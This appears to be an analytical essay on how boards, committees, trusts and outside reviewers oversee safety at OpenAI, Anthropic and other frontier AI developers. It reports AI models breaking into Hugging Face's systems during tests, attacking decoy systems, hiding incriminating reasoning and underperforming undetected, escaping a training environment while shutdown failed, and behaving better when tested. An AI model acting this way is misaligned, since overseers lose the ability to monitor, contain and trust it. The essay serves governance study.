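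After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon elected a marine scientist, John Steele, to its board. Exxon has not had a tanker spill of that size since, but this is not evidence that scientists on boards prevent spills, because Exxon also rebuilt its safety management and Congress required tankers to have double hulls.

Accident reports have a similar bias, because investigators look for weaknesses only at companies that have had an accident. The Baker panel warned that BP was probably not the only company with the weaknesses it found. If other refiners also combined their figures and relied on injury rates but had no explosion, those habits cannot fully explain Texas City. Deepwater Horizon showed that a monitor assigned to refineries will not examine drilling, but establishing that a wider remit would have saved the rig would require a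 comparison with other companies.

A fair comparison would start with every company that had a serious accident, whether or not it had another. If adding experts cut the repeat rate from 20 per cent to 10, a study would need about 200 companies that added them and 200 that didn't to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few industries have had that many serious accidents, and companies that appoint an expert after one usually also replace managers and spend more on maintenance. Counting leaks or near misses instead would give more data, but a good expert will probably encourage staff to report more of them, so their company might look worse for the first few years.

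## Who are the technical experts overseeing frontier AI developers, and what have they done?

BP and Boeing added safety specialists to their boards after fatal accidents. OpenAI, by contrast, had a leading AI researcher, Ilya Sutskever, on its board years before it released ChatGPT. In 2023 Sutskever assembled the case for dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three days after the dismissal he signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

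Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, have set up unusual bodies to oversee safety. It is much easier to find out what powers these bodies have than how they have used them.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and no shareholder could remove the non-profit's directors. The directors chose their own successors, and their legal duty was to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Three of the nine directors left during the year and the board did not replace them, leaving six in November.

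| Director | Main experience | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | AI research; OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted for it, then changed his mind |
| Greg Brockman | Software engineering; OpenAI's president and the board's chair | Lost the chair and resigned from the company |
| Sam Altman | Founding and investing in start-ups; chief executive | Lost his job |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software engineering; ran Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted for it and stayed on the next board |
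| Helen Toner | Research on AI policy at Georgetown University | Voted for it, then left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology business, including robotics | Voted for it, then left the board |

Only Sutskever and Brockman clearly count as technical experts, and both worked for Altman. D'Angelo is a borderline case, because running a website's engineering is quite different from training AI models. None of the independent directors had made a career of building AI models or doing technical research on their safety.

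On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and the reasons came out in pieces over the next two years.

Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified under oath that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

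Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters in such a case. The board relied heavily on the memo, and so mostly on one executive's evidence, much as several layers of reviewers at Davis-Besse relied on the same plant records.

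The independent directors had some evidence of their own. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two episodes more directly related to safety. In one, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that it had approved only one. In the other, a director learned from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

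Neither discovery required technical knowledge. Toner found the discrepancy by asking for a document, just as any BP director could have asked for the missing figures on leaks. The board heard the news from India by luck.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to his dismissal. This is compatible with the directors' accounts, because a director who can't rely on what the chief executive says about safety reviews has a reason to dismiss him even if no product seems dangerous yet.

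The decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with the mission.

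The directors had the legal power to hold out, but the company's employees were about to leave. The board's silence probably made this worse, since employees had heard a serious accusation with no evidence for it. WilmerHale noted that the board had acted quickly, without warning its main partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. When asked why the process was rushed, Sutskever, the director who knew the most about AI, said the board was inexperienced in board matters.

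### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

After Sutskever lost his board seat, OpenAI had no AI researcher on its governing board for almost nine months. He left the company in May 2024, and two weeks later OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board. The software executive Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Altman, D'Angelo, and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Several members were therefore reviewing their own work, much as department heads do on a nuclear plant's safety committee.

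Zico Kolter joined the board and the committee that August. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 2023 his team found ways to automate the search for text that gets a language model to bypass its safeguards. According to OpenAI (2024), he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up specialising in AI safety and security. AI developers are likely customers for such a company, so he has a reason to want more safety testing but also a reason to avoid offending them.

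The committee first spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and its members recommended making the committee more independent. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that Kolter would be the chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, as the other members. Altman and the employees no longer had seats. The committee gained the authority, together with the full board, to delay a model's release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI also disclosed that the committee had examined the safety tests for its newly released o1 model.

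For ordinary decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a group of senior employees recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Kolter's committee oversees those decisions. American nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which experts advise and the plant manager decides, but the outsiders on Kolter's committee can also stop a release.

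The committee gained a legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, secured commitments before letting it go ahead. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

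Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Under the agreement with California, he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information the board receives on AI safety (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He is the only person named in the long agreement apart from the state's attorney general. The arrangement keeps him out of decisions about profit, but also means he has no vote on the company's budget or new data centres.

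Accounts differ on how much authority the committee has to stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. Kolter described a more modest power, telling O'Brien that "we have the ability to do things like request delays" until the company has taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

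Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he considered Kolter a good choice and was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Staff matter because four directors with other careers cannot rerun a company's safety tests and would otherwise depend on the company's summaries of them.

### Paul Christiano joins

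Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 as its second AI researcher. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later worked for the US government body that tests advanced AI models.

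Christiano votes on the Foundation's board and serves on the safety committee, but like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had a seat on both boards, which overstates his power.

He kept his government job as a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that he would recuse himself in that job from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This stops him from judging OpenAI or its rivals on the government's behalf, but it also deprives the government of his judgement on the work he knows best.

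In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He called the figures subjective and did not claim to have a model behind them. A constant risk of 4 per cent a year would total about 11.5 per cent over three years, so 15 per cent implies that he expects the risk to rise to roughly 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. The one-year figure is eight times the yearly accident risk at the imaginary neglected plant described earlier, and the harm would be far greater.

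Christiano gave two main reasons. Companies may soon automate AI research, and the resulting systems could improve their successors faster than anyone can learn to control them. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it is doing. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

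Christiano's background makes him unusually useful and unusually close to the work. He will oversee former colleagues, and the training methods that worry him are related to ones he helped invent. John Stall is in a similar position at NextEra. But Christiano had published his low opinion of the industry's safeguards by the time he took his seat, so other directors have little reason to expect him to reassure them.

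### What the committee has visibly done

The committee had a lot to deal with in the summer before Christiano arrived. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unfinished model, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

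A wider pause followed. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had suspended frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and early results on Astra as its reasons. Some training stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest run until 28 August.

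On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in its *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. A model with this rating can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

A director with Kolter's training could usefully question the safety evidence. OpenAI had built decoy targets to see whether a model facing very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. A perfect record can be weak evidence, as with the safety valve that passed all 20 of its tests, so an expert would ask how many tests there were and whether Astra might have recognised the decoys.

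Another test measured how often the model refused disallowed hacking requests that used tricks to get round its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. That figure might reassure a lay director too much, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The true risk is lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has further defences behind the model's refusals. But attackers can automate such attempts, which was the subject of Kolter's own research.

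The most awkward finding was that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, the company acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A committee would have had to decide whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, and how far to trust the evidence of better behaviour if the monitoring was weaker.

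OpenAI's statements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September describe the decisions to pause, resume and release as the company's own and do not mention the committee. The committee very likely discussed Astra, since the company must brief it on major releases, and it may have insisted on some of the safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the committee had reviewed o1, but its announcements about Astra, a much more dangerous model, disclosed no such review. Christiano was appointed six days after the release, so he played no part as a committee member.

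He had been a member for less than two weeks when OpenAI's containment failed again. On 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on internet address requests. The system meant to shut it down also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its new precautions, describes training without live internet access and reviews before a model passes from research to staff use and then to the public.

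Both pauses show that OpenAI can stop work, and in both cases the visible decision was management's. The committee's clearest power is to delay a release, but the most recent hazards arose while these models were being tested and trained, long before any release. The committee also oversees development, so its members could have raised the danger earlier, but it is unclear whether they did.

In October the committee received a complaint about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It could not easily treat the complaint as a purely internal company matter. OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking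 out".

A week later, the three wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and gave their version of each case. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He believed he had followed policies that the company was still writing. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable, and said he had done so in discussion with board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had not withdrawn her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes.

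Their recommendations concerned the committee's sources of information. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for talking to outside safety groups. They feared that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues into silence. If so, the committee will have trouble learning about hazards, whatever the merits of the three cases, because its members rely on the people who work on those hazards. Boeing's employees had a formal way to reach the directors, but some still doubted they could use it safely.

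The committee does not appear to have responded publicly. It may have replied privately or looked into the dismissals, and companies have legal reasons to say little about employment disputes. But the committee could have responded to the general recommendations without raising those legal concerns.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five outside overseers with no financial stake in the company, elects most of its governing board. It votes through a special class of shares, Class T, which carries no claim on profits. The Trust's power grew in stages from 2023. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan had given directors chosen by the Trust a majority, with four of seven seats.

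Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They advise the board and senior managers, but trustees are not directors and have no vote on the company's decisions.

| Person | Background | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Runs a global health charity; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Trustee, chair |
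| Richard Fontaine | Runs a national security think tank | Trustee |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chairman of the US Federal Reserve | Trustee since summer 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist; advises the US government on defence science | Trustee since October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | AI researcher; co-founder and chief executive | Director |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president | Director, chair of the board |
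| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | Director |
| Jay Kreps | Software engineer; co-founded a data company | Director, elected by the Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founded Netflix | Director, elected by the Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; served in the White House | Director, elected by the Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician; runs the drug company Novartis | Director, elected by the Trust |

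The fifth trustee's seat was vacant when Anthropic went public in November 2026. By a strict definition, the only technical expert on its governing board is Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Boeing was in a similar position under Dennis Muilenburg. Kreps understands software and would follow a technical paper better than most, but he has not made a career of training AI models. Like Admiral Bowman at BP, Narasimhan comes from a different field, but he has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines and knows how a company should test a product that might hurt people.

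Anthropic's Trust had more knowledge of AI safety when it started than it has now. Its first five members included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had worked on the security risks of AI. Christiano left in April 2024 for the government's AI safety institute and now helps to oversee Anthropic's biggest rival. Shah is the only one of the five who remains, and none of the trustees who have joined since made a career in AI safety.

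No current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an AI safety researcher. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it described trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*), and its 2026 share filing gives the same list. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of that filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

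Anthropic has explained its choices of trustees one at a time. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and that Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience of running large scientific projects. Stubbs has also written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question. Anthropic stressed that an earlier trustee, the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had a background in law and international affairs at a time when governments were adopting AI quickly. Shah has described the Trust's job as finding directors who will balance the company's duty to shareholders with its mission.

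On that account the trustees need to be good judges of people, and a central banker or a health charity's chief executive may well be. But they also have to notice when the directors they chose are failing, and a trustee who cannot read a safety evaluation will depend on someone else to explain it. Stubbs only partly solves this problem, because he has a scientist's habits but not a specialist's knowledge. He may ask good questions about how a test worked but not notice that the company never ran another one it needed.

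Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees may not hold a financial stake in the company, but that rule doesn't cover the prospect of a well-paid job there. A trustee who hopes for such a job would have a reason to avoid displeasing the company, though nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's conduct.

The trustees' only public action has been to elect directors. Any advice they have given about particular models has remained private. Under the safety policy that Anthropic followed in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a designated senior colleague decided whether a model was safe enough to release, then informed the board and the Trust. The trustees therefore could not stop a release themselves. Their remedy for a bad decision was to replace directors, who could in turn replace the chief executive.

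### The founders' 50.1 per cent

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public added a rival centre of power. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, Anthropic proposed a single "Class F" share that a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many other shares exist, but no claim on profits.

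The terms did not change before Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, and the final prospectus that Zinner describes both have the same 50.1 per cent vote and the same majority for the Trust.

The founders would win by 50.1 to 49.9 even if every other shareholder voted against them, so they can fill the three board seats that the Trust doesn't control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no end date.

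The Trust still has the advantage in an ordinary dispute. Its four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three if all four agreed. However, one of the four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner, so the Trust does not fully control its majority.

In an extraordinary dispute, shareholders might be able to change the Trust itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original rules, which let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe for investors. The required majority was to grow over time. An early critic complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

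The 2026 filing addresses part of that complaint. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is close to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff sided with the chief executive against directors who had the legal right to dismiss him, although Anthropic's employees would have a vote, while OpenAI's had to threaten to resign.

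Whether this makes the Trust weak depends on what the employees would want. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they might side with trustees who made a convincing argument about safety. But they also own shares, and would lose money if the trustees stopped a profitable model. The trustees have not yet publicly opposed the founders on anything, so nobody knows how such a vote would go.

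### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers have no equivalent of Kolter's committee or Anthropic's Trust. The table shows the arrangements they had made public by early 2026.

| Developer | Who controls the shareholder vote | Technical knowledge on the board | Where AI safety decisions sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Page, Brin and the chairman, John Hennessy, are computer scientists | Internal councils at Google DeepMind, including one on advanced AI led by its co-founder Shane Legg |
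| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent | Zuckerberg and several founders of technology companies | Senior executives; a board committee covers risk in general |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Satya Nadella, an engineer, and Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director | Executives; a board committee on public policy reviews responsible AI |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Musk | Management; Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, has advised it without a vote |

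Alphabet's board probably has the most technical knowledge, but two of its experts are the company's controlling owners, so its independent directors have little protection if they object to a model. Meta's and xAI's directors are in the same position. Microsoft's independent directors have the most freedom to disagree with management, but none of them is an AI researcher.

Google has twice come close to having outside overseers. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks failed in 2021. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside advisory council on AI ethics that included academic computer scientists. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council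 nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

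## How much technical expertise should a frontier AI developer's board have, and in which seats?

Google's advisory council collapsed before anyone could learn whether it would work. A frontier AI developer that wants technical experts to oversee its riskiest decisions has four main options. It can give experts most of the seats on its governing board. It can keep a mostly lay board and give a small expert committee the authority to stop work. It can let lay trustees choose the directors and have experts brief the trustees. Or it can open its records to outside reviewers who have their own staff. A company can combine these designs, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do to some extent.

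Few developers have made much progress on any of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, gave nine 10 per cent or less for board oversight. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent, and Anthropic scored 25 per cent. At most of the 12, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

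### A board with a majority of technical experts

The best argument for an expert majority, such as five of nine directors, is that managers who want to release a dangerous model must persuade at least one person who understands the safety evaluation. If the board has only one expert, managers can lose that vote and still win easily. Several experts can also correct each other, whereas lay directors tend to defer to a single expert.

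The main objection is that the experts would probably share a blind spot, because most people who have trained frontier models learned how at a handful of companies, using similar methods. Until recently, for instance, many might have trusted a model's written reasoning to reveal its plans, but OpenAI's tests of Astra weakened that assumption. As the imaginary board described earlier shows, a shared blind spot can cancel most of the benefit of having several experts. A board also has to choose a chief executive, raise money and withstand pressure from investors, and Sutskever's technical knowledge was little help with those tasks in 2023.

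A company could shrink the blind spot by recruiting experts from several fields, such as computer security, biology and test design. But on any one question, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, only one or two directors would know the subject. A varied expert majority would therefore work much like a lay board with a few good specialists, but it would require more experts, who are hard to find.

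### An expert committee with stop authority

Law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose a similar design in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. They want state corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. The committee, modelled on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts, would recommend a system of safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen do not give it an explicit power to delay a release, a power OpenAI gave its own committee in 2024.

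This design places a few experts where their knowledge matters most and backs them with the board's legal authority. Lay directors can still lead on finance and on choosing the chief executive.

The objection is that the committee may have little power in practice. It normally depends on the company for its evidence, and if it can only decide on releases, it acts too late to prevent break-outs like those at OpenAI. The company's own teams might also assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a second body to do it, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board*.

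Better voting rules would solve part of this problem. Suppose a committee of five has two AI experts who object to a release and three lay members who are unsure and abstain. If stopping the release takes three votes, it goes ahead. If approving it takes three votes, it waits until managers convince the undecided members. Schuett and colleagues point out that a demanding majority or quorum can bias such a body towards inaction, so it matters a great deal whether inaction means release or delay. The company could also require three votes for approval before its largest training runs and before staff start using a new model. Managers will object, with reason, that an indecisive committee would also hold up safe and useful models. A fixed deadline for each decision would limit the delay.

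### Lay trustees and their briefings

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the leading example of lay trustees who choose directors. The argument for this design is that people from outside the field have no former colleagues at the company and no shares in its rivals, and can concentrate on whether the directors are honest and competent. According to an article by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information. Trustees also get advance notice of certain important board decisions, and Anthropic sends them the unredacted version of its plan for future safety work.

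The Trust has gained a more direct say over some risk reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's current safety policy by the research organisation GovAI, both the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Estimating it takes technical expertise, but whether rivals' conduct is a good enough reason to proceed is a moral question, which a central banker can judge as well as a computer scientist.

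The weakness of the design is that lay trustees can't easily tell what a briefing has left out. If the company's staff prepare it, the trustees are in much the same position as the Davis-Besse review board. Replacing directors is also a slow remedy, and a vacancy on the board can weaken it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the charter in force before Anthropic sold shares to the public let the chief executive break a tie. One vacancy among the Trust's four seats could therefore have let Dario Amodei decide a three-to-three vote.

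Trustees could use their right to resources to hire technical advisers who report only to them. It is unclear whether they have, and loops notes that the trust agreement is not public. Such an adviser would be cheap for a company of Anthropic's size and would remove much of the objection.

### Outside reviewers with their own staff

Outside reviewers can spend weeks inside a company's systems, which part-time directors and trustees can't do. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that reviewers need the same level of access as employees. Until recently, reviewers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on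 how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed auditing plan. Auditors would have access to models, training processes, staff, and records of how the company makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. At the lowest of the plan's four levels of assurance, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

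Anthropic tried a version of this in autumn 2026, when it gave six employees of METR, the non-profit evaluator, office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In their first findings, published in November as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. A part-time director would have struggled to reach that conclusion without help, since it depended on large amounts of private data.

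SE Gyges, a blogger, argues against this arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will, which no bank can do to a supervisor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

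METR's published disagreement with Anthropic partly answers the charge of friendliness, though the disagreement was mild and did the company little harm. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, which the company said it did to avoid helping rivals. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

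Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive the full, unredacted audit report, which would let directors check the evidence withheld from other readers. Someone on the board would have to make sense of that evidence, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside review therefore makes an expert director more useful, because the board may be the only group independent of management, apart from the reviewers, that sees the reviewers' best evidence.

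Schuett and colleagues explain that a company could also give an outside ethics board binding powers by signing a contract to follow its decisions, as Meta did for disputes over posts on Facebook and Instagram. The worst legal consequence of breaking such a contract would be damages, though, and they expect few AI companies to give up so much control. A purely advisory board can still embarrass a company by resigning. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

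Schuett and colleagues also compare ethics boards with internal audit, a team of employees who check whether a company's controls work and can give the board of directors independent support. An ethics board would add a lot to a company without a good internal audit team, but little to a company that has one. Reviewing risk controls takes particular skills and a lot of time, which part-time ethics board members usually lack. Axon's ethics board, for example, had two official meetings a year.

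| Design | Who can stop a release | Where its evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | The board | Management | Shared blind spots; too few candidates |
| Expert committee | The committee or the full board | Management, unless it has its own staff | May come in too late |
| Lay trustees | The directors, whom the trustees can replace | Briefings | Can't tell what a briefing omits |
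| Outside reviewers | Nobody on the review team | Direct access to staff, models and records | The company can limit access and redact findings |

### Do the lessons of banks, hospitals and reactors carry over?

Community banks with many bankers on the board failed more often when they faced rapid growth, unusual markets or intense competition. All three conditions hold for frontier AI developers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months, and Mowshowitz described this as a slowdown. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz also interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. Each new model may do things that no earlier one could, so experience with one model is a poor guide to the next.

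The bank evidence therefore weighs against an expert majority at an AI developer. It is much less informative about adding a second or third expert to a board like Anthropic's, because most of the banks already had at least two bankers on their boards.

It is unclear whether AI experts on a board would push a company towards risk, as many bankers did. Some of the field's best-known researchers are much more worried about the risks than the companies' managers are. But managers and founders often influence who joins a board, and a company in a race can find accomplished researchers who think the race is safe. A lay director may then mistake one expert's confidence for the opinion of the whole field.

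Hospitals learn from frequent deaths and infections, and AI developers have similar data on everyday harms. They can count how often a model helps with a forbidden request and see within days whether a new safeguard lowers the number. They have little to count for the worst risks. In early 2026, a judgement that Anthropic's models couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's own staff, because the models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Even if all 16 had agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have thought otherwise.

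Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better, which Apollo Research lists as another limit on testing the finished product. Hospital death counts don't have this problem. AI developers' closest equivalent to a hospital's infection count is a record of near misses, such as break-ins by models during security tests. If developers pooled these records, expert directors could learn from other companies' failures as well as their own.

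Nuclear utilities do this through INPO, and their shared liability for accidents gives them a reason to be frank. AI developers have no equivalent liability. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord on superintelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. These steps are promising, but a new reviewer that needs permission from the company it reviews is closer to a nuclear review board than to INPO or the NRC. The nuclear record suggests that such advisers are most effective when someone else has the power to keep the plant shut.

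### Too few experts, with too many ties

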